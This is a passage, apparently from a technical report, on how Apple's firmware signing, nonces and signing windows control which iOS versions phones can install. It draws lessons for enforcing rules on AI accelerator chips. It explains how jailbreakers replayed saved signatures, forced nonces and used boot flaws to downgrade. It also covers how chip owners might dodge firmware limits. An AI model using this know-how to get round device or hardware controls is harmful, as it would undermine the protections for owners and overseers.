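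The Mac can cancel a permission that was once valid, and enforce the cancellation without contacting a server, because it stores the policy and the nonce in different places and its main processor never has access to the nonce. The iPhone keeps its nonce in the same file as the ticket, so anyone who could restore an old file would restore the matching nonce too. A maker of AI chips could use the Mac's method to cancel old approvals, provided that the chip received a reliable signal for when to change the nonce.

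The Mac's security levels protect an owner against other people, but they would do little to stop an owner from avoiding a rule, because the owner has the password and can reach the power button. If regulators wanted firmware to restrict the owners of AI accelerators, the accelerators could not offer those owners an equivalent of Reduced Security.

### Activation Lock and Restricted Mode

Apple uses other means to restrict the use of devices that already have valid tickets. The oldest is Activation Lock, which ties a device to its owner's Apple Account. A thief can erase a locked iPhone and install the current version of iOS, and Apple's server will sign the ticket. The phone will start, but the thief cannot get past the setup screens without the owner's credentials.

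A Mac with an Apple chip enforces Activation Lock as part of its startup process. When someone erases the Mac and reinstalls macOS over a cable, the Secure Enclave creates new keys, and Apple's servers must certify one of them for Activation Lock. If the owner has reported the Mac as lost, the servers will not certify the key, and the Mac cannot create the LocalPolicy it needs to start the new copy of macOS.

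Apple can also disable copies of macOS that are already installed on a Mac. When the owner makes the Mac inactive through Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices, this can delete the installed systems' nonces from the Secure Storage Component. Those systems then won't start because their policies no longer match a stored nonce. The recovery system has a separate nonce and keeps working, so the owner can enter the account password there to make the other systems usable again. This gives Apple control over continued use, although the Mac presumably has to be online to receive the command.

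In July 2026, 9to5Mac found code in a test version of iOS 27 for a "Restricted Mode" that would block most apps on a financed iPhone after missed payments. Its follow-up, *Apple says iOS 27 ‘Restricted Mode’ isn’t for new Upgrade program leases*, describes how the code works. The lender's app enrolls the phone, checks whether the borrower is keeping to the contract and, if not, has iOS block other apps. A financing lock can also appear when someone sets up the phone again after erasing it. The lender does not appear to get the phone's location. Nothing in the description involves withholding a ticket, and a restricted phone still starts normally.

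In Apple's first public comment on Restricted Mode, a spokesman told The Verge that Apple Upgrade, a leasing program with the payments company Klarna, would involve "no limitations put on device functionality due to missed payments", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Says iOS 27 ‘Restricted Mode’ Isn’t for Users Who Miss Payments* (2026). Apple had just announced the program, and many people assumed that it was connected to Restricted Mode. Apple did not explain what Restricted Mode was for.

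It did so on December 7, 2026, in a support document about a program called Managed Financing. *iPhone Managed Financing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the central passage. If a buyer misses a payment, the lender may restrict some apps and functions, depending on the contract. Eleven apps remain available, including Phone, Messages, Settings, the App Store and Wallet. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s new 'Managed Financing' puts iPhones into Restricted Mode over missed payments* (2026), the program covers new purchases of an iPhone 15 or later running at least iOS 27.2. The reseller must enroll the phone before the buyer sets it up. The program began in South Africa, and Apple plans to extend it to more countries in the coming months.

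Apple has confirmed that lenders can restrict a phone and has specified which apps they must leave available. The passages that Tsai and MacDailyNews report do not mention the financing lock after an erase, so the evidence for that is still 9to5Mac's reading of the test version.

That lock matters because the app restrictions are part of iOS. A borrower who could install a version older than iOS 27.2 might remove them, unless the lock then stopped the phone from activating. Lenders therefore also benefit when Apple stops signing old versions.

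## How Apple closes a signing window

Apple closes a signing window by removing a version from the list its server checks. The server then refuses requests for tickets for that version, without any change to the phones themselves.

On September 21, 2026, for example, Apple stopped signing iOS 26.6.2, a week after releasing iOS 27. The next day, iPhones on iOS 26.6.2 still started as usual, but owners who tried to go back to it from iOS 27 got an error. WinFuture's *iOS 27 Update* (2026) notes that having a saved copy of the IPSW firmware file does not prevent this.

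After Apple releases a new iOS version, the phone's settings no longer offer the previous one, but Apple's server keeps signing it for a while. During this time, users can go back to it with the Finder on a Mac or the Apple Devices app on Windows, as MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.2.1* explains. The restore erases the phone, and according to WinFuture's *Über Umwege* (2026), a phone on iOS 26 generally cannot use a backup made under iOS 27. To keep their data, owners therefore need a backup made before the update.

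### How long Apple waits

Someone outside Apple usually reports a closure after noticing that the server has started refusing to sign a version. *iPhone users running iOS 27 can no longer downgrade to iOS 26* (Mendes, 2026) credits Aaron Perris, who posted the discovery on X. The table lists seven closures from 2025 and 2026.

| Version closed | Successor | Successor released | Signing reported stopped | Days between |
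|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.5 | iOS 18.6 | July 29, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | 7 |
| iOS 18.6.2 | iOS 26 | September 15, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 7 |
| iOS 26.1 | iOS 26.2 | December 12, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 7 |
| iOS 26.2 | iOS 26.2.1 | January 26, 2026 | February 2, 2026 | 7 |
| iOS 26.4 | iOS 26.4.1 | April 8, 2026 | April 15, 2026 | 7 |
| iOS 26.5.1 | iOS 26.5.2 | June 29, 2026 | July 7, 2026 | 8 |
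| iOS 26.6.2 | iOS 27 | September 14, 2026 | September 21, 2026 | 7 |

The closing dates come from news reports, so Apple may have stopped signing a little earlier. That could explain the one gap of eight days. Hall (2026) reported that closure in *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release*, published before 7 a.m. California time, and wrote that Apple had given iOS 26.5.2 a full week.

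How long Apple keeps signing an old version of iOS barely depends on how dangerous that version is. Apple kept signing the older version for about a week after each of four updates that differed in urgency. iOS 18.6 fixed more than 20 vulnerabilities, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 18.5* (2025). iOS 26.2 fixed two critical zero-days (flaws that become known before the maker has a fix), according to Mendes's *Apple stops signing iOS 26.1, here’s what that means*. With iOS 26.5.2, Apple brought forward some security fixes planned for a later version, citing the risk of AI-powered hacking. iOS 26.4.1 was a more ordinary update, with repairs to iCloud syncing and to theft protection on company phones, according to MacRumors' April 2026 report on the closure of iOS 26.4.

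Apple seems to keep the window open until it knows whether the new version works. Hall writes that Apple closes a window once an update has proved generally free of major issues, and Christoffel describes the same waiting period in *iOS 26.5 won’t let users downgrade to prior update any longer*. Both journalists are interpreting a pattern rather than quoting Apple, but their explanation fits the dates. During that week, an owner whose phone has problems after an update can return to the old version. An attacker with physical access to the phone can also do this to bring back a flaw that Apple has just described publicly.

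When updates follow each other quickly, Apple generally keeps signing each old version for about a week after that version's immediate successor comes out. Apple released iOS 18.6.2 on August 20, 2025, only days after iOS 18.6.1. By August 22 it had stopped signing iOS 18.6, a little over a week after 18.6.1 came out, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 18.6, Downgrading No Longer an Option* (2025). It was still signing 18.6.1 at that point and stopped a little over a week after 18.6.2 came out, as 9to5Mac reported. iOS 26.5 may be an exception. Hall reports that Apple closed it along with 26.5.1, and if Apple did close both at once, 26.5 stayed open until its second successor was a week old.

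In September 2026, a week after Apple stopped signing iOS 26.6.2, its server was still signing the release candidate of the older iOS 26.6.1, a nearly final test version (build 23G82). WinFuture reported on September 28 that the German site Deskmodder had used it to downgrade an iPhone 14 from iOS 27 to iOS 26 without unofficial software. This looks like an oversight, though Apple may have had a reason. The server compares hashes, and a test version with different files has different hashes, so Apple has to remove it from the list separately.

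### Different windows for different models and routes

Each request includes the phone's chip type and circuit board, so the server can apply different rules to different models. For phones too old to run the current iOS, Apple keeps signing the newest version they can run. When Apple stopped signing iOS 26.2 on February 2, 2026, it also stopped signing 12.5.7, 15.8.5, 16.7.12 and 18.7.3, but it kept signing newer versions of iOS 12, 15, 16 and 18 for older devices. The iPhone 5s, released in 2013, could therefore still get a ticket for iOS 12.5.8.

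If Apple signed no iOS version for an old phone, the phone would have nothing to install when it needed a restore. In July 2026, Apple briefly stopped signing versions for several older devices and then resumed, as Mendes (2026) reports in *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads*.

Apple can also block a downgrade without refusing to sign the older version, by not publishing the firmware file that the downgrade needs. In September 2025, it released iOS 18.7 on the same day as iOS 26. A week later it stopped signing iOS 18.6.2 but kept signing 18.7. Owners still couldn't downgrade from iOS 26 to 18.7, because Apple offered no 18.7 firmware files (IPSWs) for phones that can run iOS 26, according to Mendes in *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6.2, blocking iOS 26 downgrades*.

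heise's *Discontinued* describes iOS 18.7 as available only for certain older devices, but that seems to be true only of the restore files. One MacRumors reader wrote of keeping an iPhone 11 Pro Max on iOS 18.7, and Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* (2026) lists the iPhone 11 and later as able to run iOS 26.3. That reader's phone must have received iOS 18.7 through its own updater.

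Apple repeated the arrangement a year later. It released iOS 26.7 alongside iOS 27, but only through the phone's updater. *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.6.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 27* (Levytam, 2026) also reports that there was no restore image. A phone on iOS 26.6.2 could update to 26.7, and Apple's server must have signed a ticket for each phone that did. A phone on iOS 27 could not go back to 26.7, because that requires a full restore, which needs a restore image. Once Apple also stopped signing 26.6.2, the only way back to iOS 26 was the overlooked release candidate.

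Some phones can also install a version after Apple is reported to have stopped signing it. When Apple stopped signing iOS 18.5 for downgrades in August 2025, phones on earlier versions could still install it for another 90 days through a delayed-update method called DelayOTA, which iDownloadBlog describes in *iOS 18.5 officially unsigned, stopping downgrades from iOS 18.6*. The server evidently treats upgrades to 18.5 differently from downgrades. A report that Apple "no longer signs" a version usually refers to restores by cable.

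### The recall of January 2026

Apple can stop signing a version it has just released, so that no one else can install it. It did this in January 2026, after an update meant to make emergency calls more reliable in Australia left some phones unable to connect to their network.

If a phone's own network is down, the phone should place calls to Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero (000), over any other network within reach. Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, reports that this went wrong during a fatal outage at the operator Optus in September 2025. In December, Apple included a fix for the iPhone 12 models in iOS 26.2 and said that the iPhone XS, XR and 11 were not affected. In late January, it widened its warning, listing models from the iPhone 6 to the iPhone 12 as possibly affected and encouraging their owners to update.

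On Monday, January 26, Apple released iOS 26.2.1 for current phones and iOS 18.7.4, 16.7.13, 15.8.6 and 12.5.8 for older ones. The updates for older phones fixed no security flaws, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing Newly Released iOS Updates for Older iPhones*. The iOS 12 and 15 updates mainly replaced a certificate that expires in January 2027. Without the new certificate, iMessage, FaceTime and Apple Account sign-in would stop working.

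Complaints began within a day. Reg F (2026), in *No Calls or SMS after iOS16.7.13 earlier today*, a thread on Apple's support forum, described two iPhone 8 Plus phones on Telstra's network that could no longer make calls, send texts or use 4G, and asked whether it was possible to go back. Telstra listed the iPhone 8, 8 Plus and X running iOS 16.7.13 as the devices that might be affected in *We've identified an issue with some older Apple devices connecting to our* (2026), a notice it updated several times.

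By 6 p.m. on Wednesday, January 28, Australian eastern time, Apple had paused all four updates for older phones. Phones could still list an update after the server stopped signing it. One owner on the forum tried to install iOS 16.7.13 and got a message that it was "temporarily unavailable". Narromine News reported that police forces in several states and in the Australian Capital Territory advised people with older Apple devices to delay updating.

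By early Thursday in Australia, Apple had resumed signing iOS 18.7.4, 15.8.6 and 12.5.8, but not 16.7.13. Apple did not say why it had stopped signing all four. It may have done so as a precaution, then resumed signing three of them after tracing the fault to 16.7.13.

The first fix came at 3:30 that afternoon as a carrier settings update, Telstra 54.1. Carrier settings control how a phone uses an operator's network. Apple can change them without replacing iOS, so the fix worked on phones already running the withdrawn version, though their owners had to download it over Wi-Fi. On February 2, Apple released iOS 16.7.14 with a lasting fix, as MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 16.7.14 to Address iPhone X and iPhone 8 Emergency* (2026) reported.

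EFTM (2026), an Australian technology site, reported that "potentially thousands" of Telstra customers were affected. Optus and TPG, the other main operators, said their networks had no such problem. It is less clear how many people could not have reached 000. In its first notices, Telstra said the fault affected these calls too. On Thursday morning it added that 000 calls would connect automatically over another network if one was available, possibly after about a minute. That would not have helped where only Telstra had coverage. An independent review of the Optus outage had also found that people were unlikely to wait through a silence that long.

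Closing the window kept more phones from installing the faulty update but did not help those that already had it. Their owners could go back to the previous version, 16.7.12, because Apple was still signing it, and several people on the forum reported doing so. However, one owner wrote that staff at the Apple Store in Canberra had confirmed that older iPhones running 16.7.12 might be unable to call 000 in the situation the update was meant to fix.

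Going back to an earlier version of iOS also left some people unable to restore their backups. According to Apple's *Restore an iPhone, iPad or iPod touch that needs a newer version*, a backup may require a newer version of iOS than the one on the phone. Normally the owner updates the phone and then restores the backup. In the last days of January, however, owners with a backup that required iOS 16.7.13 could not update to that version because Apple had withdrawn it.

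A MacRumors reader put an iPhone X back on 16.7.12 as soon as news of the fault appeared, without knowing that the phone had backed itself up under 16.7.13 the night before. The reader could not restore that backup and called the phone "bricked". Another owner in the forum thread had the same problem but found an iCloud backup from about a week earlier, and lost only the data added since. These are individual accounts, and nobody has counted such cases. Backups made under 16.7.13 should have become usable again on February 2, because 16.7.14 is a newer version.

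### How a rollback counter would have behaved

Apple could not have carried out this recall with a rollback counter alone. Give iOS 16.7.12, 16.7.13 and 16.7.14 the version numbers 12, 13 and 14, and let *c* again be the number in the counter. To block version 13, Apple would have to raise *c* to 14, which would also block version 12. In the last days of January, Apple's server blocked 13 and allowed 12, and no value of *c* can do that. The counter also rises only when a phone runs newer firmware that raises it. Version 14 did not exist yet on January 28, so Apple could not have used the counter to keep people from installing version 13.

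If version 13 had raised the counter to 13, the owners who lost their network could not have gone back to version 12 either. A maker can reduce this risk by waiting to raise the counter until a new version has proved reliable, much as Apple waits a week before closing a window. But if the counter is stored in fuses, the maker can't lower it to correct a mistake.

| Question | Apple's signing server | Rollback counter in fuses |
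|---|---|---|
| Can the maker undo a block? | Yes, by putting the version back on the list | No |
| Can it block one version and allow an older one? | Yes | No |
| Can it make an exception for one device? | Yes, by chip ID | Not with the counter alone |
| Does an installation need a network? | Yes | No |
| How does a block reach a device? | The server refuses the next request | The device must first run firmware that raises the counter |
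| What if the maker shuts down its servers? | No new installations | Installations continue from saved files |

The two approaches also differ after long storage. Suppose an owner leaves two phones in a drawer for five years. One is an iPhone, and the other relies on a counter, which stands at 5. During that time, the second phone's maker raises the number in its newest firmware to 9 because of security flaws. Both phones still start their old firmware when the owner takes them out.

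Now a thief tries to install firmware number 6, which has a well-known flaw, on both phones. The phone with the counter accepts it because 6 is greater than 5 and the phone has no record of later versions. The iPhone would need a new ticket, which Apple's server grants or refuses according to its current list. Five years of Apple's decisions therefore protect the iPhone, even though none of them were sent to it. However, if the iPhone's software is damaged and Apple no longer runs the server, nobody can repair it with a restore, while the other phone's owner needs only a copy of the firmware.

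A counter and a signing server can work together, and Apple may already combine them through its security epoch. A maker of AI accelerators could use a counter to enforce a minimum firmware version even without a network, and a server for decisions it might need to reverse or limit to certain chips.

### Phones that stay on old versions

Neither method forces anyone to install an update. WinFuture notes that owners still on iOS 26 can keep using it without restrictions, and that they lose the ability to return to it only if they install iOS 27. An owner who dislikes what they have heard about an update therefore has a reason to avoid it.

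Some owners choose to stay on an old version. When MacRumors reported the closure of iOS 26.2 in February 2026, several readers commented that they had never left iOS 18. One was on 18.7.2, and another was "forever stuck on 18.6.2" until Apple sorted out the new design. Apple had stopped signing 18.6.2 more than four months earlier, without affecting that reader's phone. People who comment on Apple news are not typical owners, so their comments are weak evidence of how common this choice is.

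Owners of AI accelerators could have a much stronger motive to decline updates. If an update added limits on how they may use their chips, they could avoid those limits by keeping the earlier firmware. Closing the signing window for that firmware would only stop owners who had already updated from going back to it. Imposing the limits on the others would take something like the expiring licenses mentioned earlier.

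Apple mostly relies on persuasion. For the first weeks after it released iOS 27, phones on iOS 26 showed iOS 26 updates prominently and listed iOS 27 under "Also Available". On October 8, 2026, Apple made iOS 27.0.1 the main offer and moved iOS 26.7.1 to the smaller section at the bottom, according to MacRumors.

Apple also still patches older systems, which protects people who stay on iOS 18 or 26 but install the minor updates. In late October 2026, it released iOS 26.7.2 and 18.7.11 along with iOS 27.2. According to MacRumors, the two older-system updates fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, a part of the system that draws images, and Apple said attackers may already have exploited the flaw in targeted attacks. Some of the phones that received iOS 18.7.11 cannot run anything newer, so the release is not evidence of how many owners stay on iOS 18 by choice.

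Phones without such fixes become easier targets over time, because Apple publishes the details of a flaw only once a fix is available. After the release of iOS 26.2, Mendes warned that attackers might increasingly target people still on the older version, because the two zero-days were now public. Apple stopped signing iOS 26.1 a week later, which prevented updated phones from going back to it, but phones still running it had both flaws.

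## How saved signatures were replayed, 2009 to 2011

When Apple stops signing a firmware version, its server issues no new approvals for it, but the signatures on earlier approvals remain valid. Between 2009 and 2011, jailbreakers exploited this on a large scale by saving approvals while Apple was still signing a version and using them to install it after Apple had stopped.

### A challenge that never changed

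An iPhone sends Apple's server a challenge, and the server signs an answer to it. The challenge must be new each time to prevent replay, but the iPhone 3GS always sent its chip ID. Apple's signature for each firmware file covered the file, which was the same for everyone, and the chip ID, which never changed, so a saved signature stayed valid for the life of the phone. Jay Freeman, the jailbreaker who writes as saurik, called replaying such an answer a "beginner's attack" and was surprised that Apple had not used even a simple random number.

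The server sometimes added random data to its responses, as saurik noted in 2013. This evidently did not prevent replay, because the phone had not generated the data and so had nothing to compare it with.

### A substitute for Apple's server

While Apple was still signing a firmware version, someone sent Apple's server a phone's chip ID and the list of firmware files, and stored the signatures that came back. After Apple stopped signing that version, the restore program contacted a substitute server, which looked up the chip ID and returned the stored signatures. The phone accepted them because it checked that Apple had signed them but did not check which server had sent them. Replaying signatures therefore required neither Apple's private key nor a flaw in the phone's signature check.

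GeoHot's website, which began collecting signatures in June 2009, stored only one per phone. It was for a bootloader with a known flaw, the only file a jailbreak strictly needed. But nobody had yet written a tool that could use that signature by itself, so saurik collected the signatures for every file in a firmware version so that iTunes could do a normal restore. If the substitute server had no stored answer to a request, it passed the request to Apple and kept a copy of the reply.

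saurik finished this system only shortly before Apple stopped signing iPhone OS 3.0 in September 2009. By then it had signatures for over 50,000 iPhone 3GS units. Many other owners missed the deadline, and saurik could not help them return to 3.0, because the server could only repeat answers that Apple had already given. It began collecting signatures for version 3.1 instead.

Even with saved signatures, restoring 3.0 on phones that had already moved to 3.1 stopped with an error near the end. According to saurik, 3.1 had also updated the modem, and the modem update included in 3.0 then failed. Owners needed another tool to get the phone to start. One commenter on iClarified's report about the new server had never installed 3.1, and successfully used the saved signatures to reinstall 3.0 after the phone broke down.

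### From one server to millions of phones

saurik's service kept a list of the chip IDs of all phones that used it, eventually tens of millions, and requested signatures for later versions on the owners' behalf. iClarified's *Nearly 1,000,000 Newly Jailbroken Devices in Just 3 Days* gives an idea of the pace in January 2012. After the release of one jailbreak, about 957,000 iPhone 4S and iPad 2 devices contacted the server of Cydia, saurik's app installer, within three days. They did so partly to find out which signatures it had for them.

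One person could request signatures for millions of phones because Apple's server did not check whether the sender had the phone. But the requests were easy to spot. An ordinary owner requests a signature for one phone, usually only when installing something, while saurik requested them for every phone on the list at each new release, with an average of hundreds of thousands of phones per server. saurik wrote that at this scale it became very obvious how to shut the operation down. By April 2013, the central service had been unable to make these requests for a couple of years.

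saurik did not describe what Apple had done to stop it, and one report from the time was wrong. In April 2011, a jailbreak developer known as chpwn announced that Apple had blocked all of Amazon's servers in order to cut off saurik's. iClarified's *Apple Blocks Saurik's SHSH Servers* (2011) carried the news and then a correction. saurik had replied that an error in the service's own code had kept it from saving new signatures.

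The solution was to have the phones make the requests. saurik first planned for each phone to collect signatures for other people's phones as well, but the released version of Cydia made requests only for the phone it was running on and uploaded the results. From Cydia 1.1, it did this automatically whenever the owner opened the app, according to The iPhone Wiki's *Cydia SHSH Server*. Each request now came from the internet address of the phone it was for, so Apple could no longer identify the collector by counting requests per sender.

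After the change, anyone could upload damaged or false data. MuscleNerd, the developer of the jailbreaking tool redsn0w, outlined for saurik how an iPhone checks its signatures at startup. saurik's server then ran the same check on every upload.

### The arguments over going back

saurik recommended the service even to people who never meant to jailbreak. Suppose an update breaks the email account or the to-do list that a business depends on. Apple will not let the owner go back, but the saved signatures will. The Apple news site TUAW made the same point when it introduced TUAW's *Saurik live chat*, which it addressed to all iPhone users.

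Some owners wanted to undo an update for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking. In October 2010, Bianca Wofford of San Diego sued Apple, alleging that iOS 4 had made the iPhone 3G "virtually unusable" and that Apple prevented a return to iOS 3 in order to sell newer phones. The judge threw the case out, as AppleInsider's *Judge tosses iBrick lawsuit over iOS 4 slowing iPhone 3G* reported.

App developers needed old versions of iOS for testing. Marco Arment, who developed the reading app Instapaper, complained in *How to test your app on older iOS releases* (2012) that Apple made it very difficult to support anything but the current system. Most developers supported versions going back at least 12 to 18 months but could not install them on their test phones. Large companies could keep boxes of old devices to test on. Arment also suggested that the need might be modest, since Instapaper had just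 begun to require iOS 5, then six months old, and surprisingly few users objected.

In August 2010, after iOS 4.0.2 fixed a security flaw involving PDF files, chpwn argued that Apple's signing server served only to prevent jailbreaking, and that a jailbroken phone on 4.0.1 with saurik's fix was just as secure as one on 4.0.2. Daring Fireball's *Nope* (2010) answered that the purpose was security and support, and that Apple was not going to support a return to a version with known vulnerabilities, let alone trust a fix from a jailbreak developer.

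chpwn may have been right about the repair, but the claim that signing had no other purpose went too far, because it also protects owners against downgrade attacks. Saved signatures brought that danger back. saurik's server recognized a phone by its chip ID, so a thief with the phone could presumably have obtained the same signatures as the owner. Apple gave this danger as its reason for the nonce in 2012.

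Wofford's and Arment's complaints still stand despite that danger. Apple refused to let any iPhone owner go back to an earlier version. It could have allowed this for owners who proved who they were, much as it now lets Mac owners choose a lower security level.

### What the nonce ended in 2011

Jailbreakers expected the change more than a year ahead. In early 2010, the developer of a program for saving signatures noticed a new entry called APTicket in the server's traffic and guessed that Apple would add an expiration date to each approval. GeoHot replied, "guess someone at Apple finally read a book on security." -aggie- copied the prediction and the reply into a MacRumors forum thread, *Apple to Block SHSH Downgrade With Next iPhone*.

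Apple used a nonce instead of a date. In June 2011, the iPhone Dev Team examined the test version of iOS 5 and found that the ticket now depended partly on a random number and changed with every restore. MacStories' *Apple Blocks SHSH Blob Method Of Downgrading Firmware Versions In iOS 5* quotes the group's conclusion that "replayed APTickets are useless." The Next Web's *Apple “steps up its game”, new iOS 5 firmware to block downgrades* (2011) wrongly reported that a new ticket was generated at each reboot rather than at each restore.

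A saved ticket would now work only if the phone happened to generate the same nonce again. iH8sn0w described the nonce as a string of 72 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values, and put the odds of a repeat at one in

16⁷² ≈ 5 × 10⁸⁶

No collection of saved tickets could overcome those odds. But the calculation assumes that the phone picks a new random number every time, and later attacks targeted that assumption.

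The loss affected owners most when their phones broke down. A participant in *SHSH blob game changer in iOS5 dev team*, a forum thread started by the user "this is funah", described someone who buys a phone with iOS 5.0 and jailbreaks it. Apple then releases 5.1, which has no jailbreak. If the phone breaks down and needs a restore, the owner must install 5.1, even with a saved ticket for 5.0.

Signatures saved for iOS 4 kept working because the boot ROMs in devices already sold still accepted the old format for the first bootloader. An iPad 2 owner with saved data for both iOS 4 and iOS 5 could even bypass the new protection by downgrading from iOS 6 to iOS 4 and then upgrading to iOS 5.

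According to saurik, this detour mattered only for the iPad 2. Older devices had a boot ROM flaw that made it unnecessary, and newer ones could never run iOS 4. Apple never fixed the gap, which thus disappeared as people replaced their devices.

### The useless iOS 6 tickets

Cydia kept collecting tickets after 2011 because other flaws still made them usable on some older devices. On April 9, 2013, saurik announced that all the tickets Cydia had requested for iOS 6.0 to 6.1.2 were useless. These tickets had missing files but had still passed saurik's signature check.

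The omission arose because Cydia's request software was written when Apple signed each file separately. It listed only files with a partial digest, which the older format needed, but some files that a ticket must cover had no partial digest. The software had collected working tickets for iOS 5 for about a year, so the omission presumably first mattered in iOS 6.

iOS 6 had been out for months before anyone found the mistake, and saurik gave several reasons for the delay:

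- saurik had expected tickets to make the service obsolete, knew them mostly from other developers' explanations, and had never used one.
- The developers whose tools installed old versions also had their own software for requesting tickets, and they tested with those.
- Users whose restores failed blamed themselves or assumed that the tools needed an update.
- Few people had a reason to try. At first iOS 6 had no jailbreak that survived a restart, so people wanted to go back to iOS 5 instead. Once such a jailbreak existed, they could simply install the current version.

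The damage was limited because 74.2 percent of Cydia's users had devices on which no one knew how to use a saved iOS 6 ticket. The remaining 25.8 percent could use redsn0w to copy the complete ticket for the version their device was running, but not for versions they had already left. Some got another chance on July 26, 2013, when Apple's server briefly signed iOS 6.0.x again. iClarified's *Save Your iOS 6.0.x SHSH Blobs Right Now* (2013) urged readers to hurry, then added that Apple already seemed to have stopped signing it.

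The only full test of a saved ticket is a restore, which erases the phone, so most owners would not try one until they had to. By then Apple had usually stopped signing the version, and nobody could replace a faulty ticket. MuscleNerd changed redsn0w so that people would discover a similar mistake while Apple was still signing the version, probably on the first day. An AI data center that stored approvals for emergencies would face the same problem. It could test the stored copies by using them to restore a few spare chips before the signer withdrew the version.

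### Lessons for designing a signer

Every boot stage that accepts an approval, including the boot ROM, must check for a fresh nonce. Apple introduced the nonce too late to add this check to the boot ROM of devices it had already sold, so a maker of AI chips would need to build the check into the boot ROM before selling its first chip.

The signer should also check that a request comes from the chip it names. A chip ID cannot prove this, because it is not secret. Jeffrey Paul (2023) points out that anyone watching the traffic during a major Mac update can link the chip ID to an internet address. Proof requires a secret inside the chip. iPhones already had one in 2012, an encryption key called the UID, but according to Apple, neither it nor its suppliers kept a record of the key. Apple's server therefore could not check an answer computed with the UID. A maker could instead give each chip its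 own private key, record the matching public key at the factory, and have the chip sign a fresh challenge from the server.

*FIDEM* (2026) proposes a similar method for proving which set of network restrictions applies to each internet-connected device. Every device keeps a private key in tamper-resistant memory and uses it to answer a challenge from the network's controller. Someone who has only watched earlier exchanges cannot compute a valid answer. This method also depends on a number that the device must never reuse.

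Proof of this kind would have stopped saurik's central server, which had millions of chip IDs but none of the phones. Cydia could still have made requests from the owners' own phones, which could have answered the challenge. A signer therefore needs the nonce as well, so that saved signatures can't be replayed.

Limits on bulk requests are the weakest of these protections. They can stop a central collector, but saurik got around them by spreading the requests across users' phones. They would also be harder to set for AI chips, because a data center might legitimately update thousands of accelerators at once from one network. The signer could instead check the chip IDs against a record of which chips each operator owns.

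## How later attacks went after the nonce and the boot ROM

A saved ticket for iOS 5 or later works only if the phone accepts the old nonce in it. None of the attacks described here forged Apple's signature. Some made the phone skip the nonce check or repeat an old nonce. The most serious took control of the boot ROM, which performs the first check.

### Restores that let an old ticket through

The first gap was in iOS 5, where owners of an iPad 2, iPad 3 or iPhone 4S could use saved tickets to move between iOS 5 versions, a trick known as "re-restore". saurik believed that these devices failed to reset the nonce at some point, so a ticket for the old nonce still matched. In 2012, iH8sn0w explained instead that the device did generate new nonces, but a restore could finish without a ticket, and the restore program could write a saved ticket into storage as if it were an ordinary firmware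 file. After a restart, the device treated that ticket as its own and accepted bootloaders of the same version or newer without requiring a ticket for the current nonce.

iH8sn0w's account is probably right. The iPhone Wiki credits iH8sn0w and the iPhone Dev Team with finding the flaw independently, while saurik knew of it only secondhand. If so, the random numbers were fine. The attack worked because the device required a fresh nonce for a restore but not for an ordinary start, and someone could place an old ticket where the device looked for one at a start.

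Apple closed the loophole in iOS 6. A restore without a ticket failed immediately, and the device checked the type of every file it wrote, so a ticket could no longer pass as another type of file. Owners who stayed on iOS 5 kept the loophole because it was in their software.

Some devices with the A7, Apple's first 64-bit phone chip, generated certain supposedly random nonces repeatedly. Apple's server signs whatever nonce hash a request contains, so an owner could collect tickets for the common nonces during the signing window and later restart the device until one of those nonces appeared.

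Suppose a device generates only *k* different nonces, all equally likely, and its owner has tickets for *m* of them. Each restart succeeds with probability *m*/*k*, so the owner needs *k*/*m* restarts on average. With 1,000 possible nonces and 5 tickets, that is 200 restarts, which is tedious but possible. This attack requires no jailbreak and no flaw in the signature check. A maker of AI chips would need to test the nonces that finished chips actually generate, because reviewing the design would not reveal the problem.

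iOS 9 had a simpler flaw. If a ticket contained no nonce at all, 32-bit devices did not treat this as a mismatch and continued with the restore. Those tickets had valid signatures, so Apple's server must at some point have signed requests without a nonce. A public tool released on April 2, 2017 exploited the flaw without needing a jailbreak. According to The iPhone Wiki, it gave 32-bit devices a way back to versions with a jailbreak after more than 17 months in which no version that Apple was signing had one. A rule that the nonce must be present, like the rule for the board type in most of Apple's newer certificates, would have stopped this.

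### A bootloader written before the nonce existed

The iPad 2's route through iOS 4 did not depend on a mistake in the newer software. The iOS 4.3 version of the first bootloader has no nonce check, and a saved blob was enough to get it past the boot ROM. It then started the next bootloader, from iOS 5, because that bootloader's old-format signature was valid. The iOS 5 version of the first bootloader would have required a fresh ticket, but it never ran.

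iH8sn0w warned that iPads with a cellular connection might have network problems afterwards. The detour did not get old firmware past the modem's separate check.

Apple could not close this gap on devices it had already sold, but it did so on new devices starting with the A7 chip, whose boot ROM rejects the old signatures.

### Choosing the nonce

On 64-bit phones, jailbreakers found they could choose the nonce. When a phone updates itself, it requests a ticket, restarts and must then present the same nonce, so it has to store the number somewhere that survives a restart. Jailbreakers call this stored number the seed or generator, and software with enough control over the running system can overwrite it.

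Phone A from the earlier examples has a saved ticket for the nonce 7291. A year after the first restore, the phone generated the nonce 8846 and rejected the ticket. But if the phone has a jailbreak, its owner can write 7291 back into storage, so the nonce is no longer random. The phone then hashes 7291, gets d4, and finds the same value in the ticket, with every check working as Apple designed it.

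This became known as the Prometheus method in 2016. The iPhone Wiki's *Nonce* describes it as a way to use tickets on the A7 and later chips, even though those chips always require a nonce. The method did not require a complete jailbreak. The iPhone Wiki's *PhœnixNonce* describes a program from August 2017 that could set the nonce on 64-bit devices running iOS 9.3.4 or 9.3.5 but did little else.

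The method had two practical limits. The owner first needed control of the version the phone was running, so it did not help someone who had already updated to a version without a known flaw. The owner also needed to know the number used for the saved ticket. The ticket contains only that number's hash, and nobody can work backwards from d4 to 7291 if the hash function is sound.

An owner who had never saved a ticket could sometimes copy one from the phone, using a feature added to PhœnixNonce a day after its release. The phone stores the matching nonce beside the ticket, so the copy includes everything needed to return later to the firmware version the ticket was issued for.

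Apple could fix the flaws that let people write to the stored number, but each fix protected only the phones that installed it. To limit the method more permanently, Apple changed how the chip turns the stored number into a nonce hash.

### Tying the nonce to a secret in the chip

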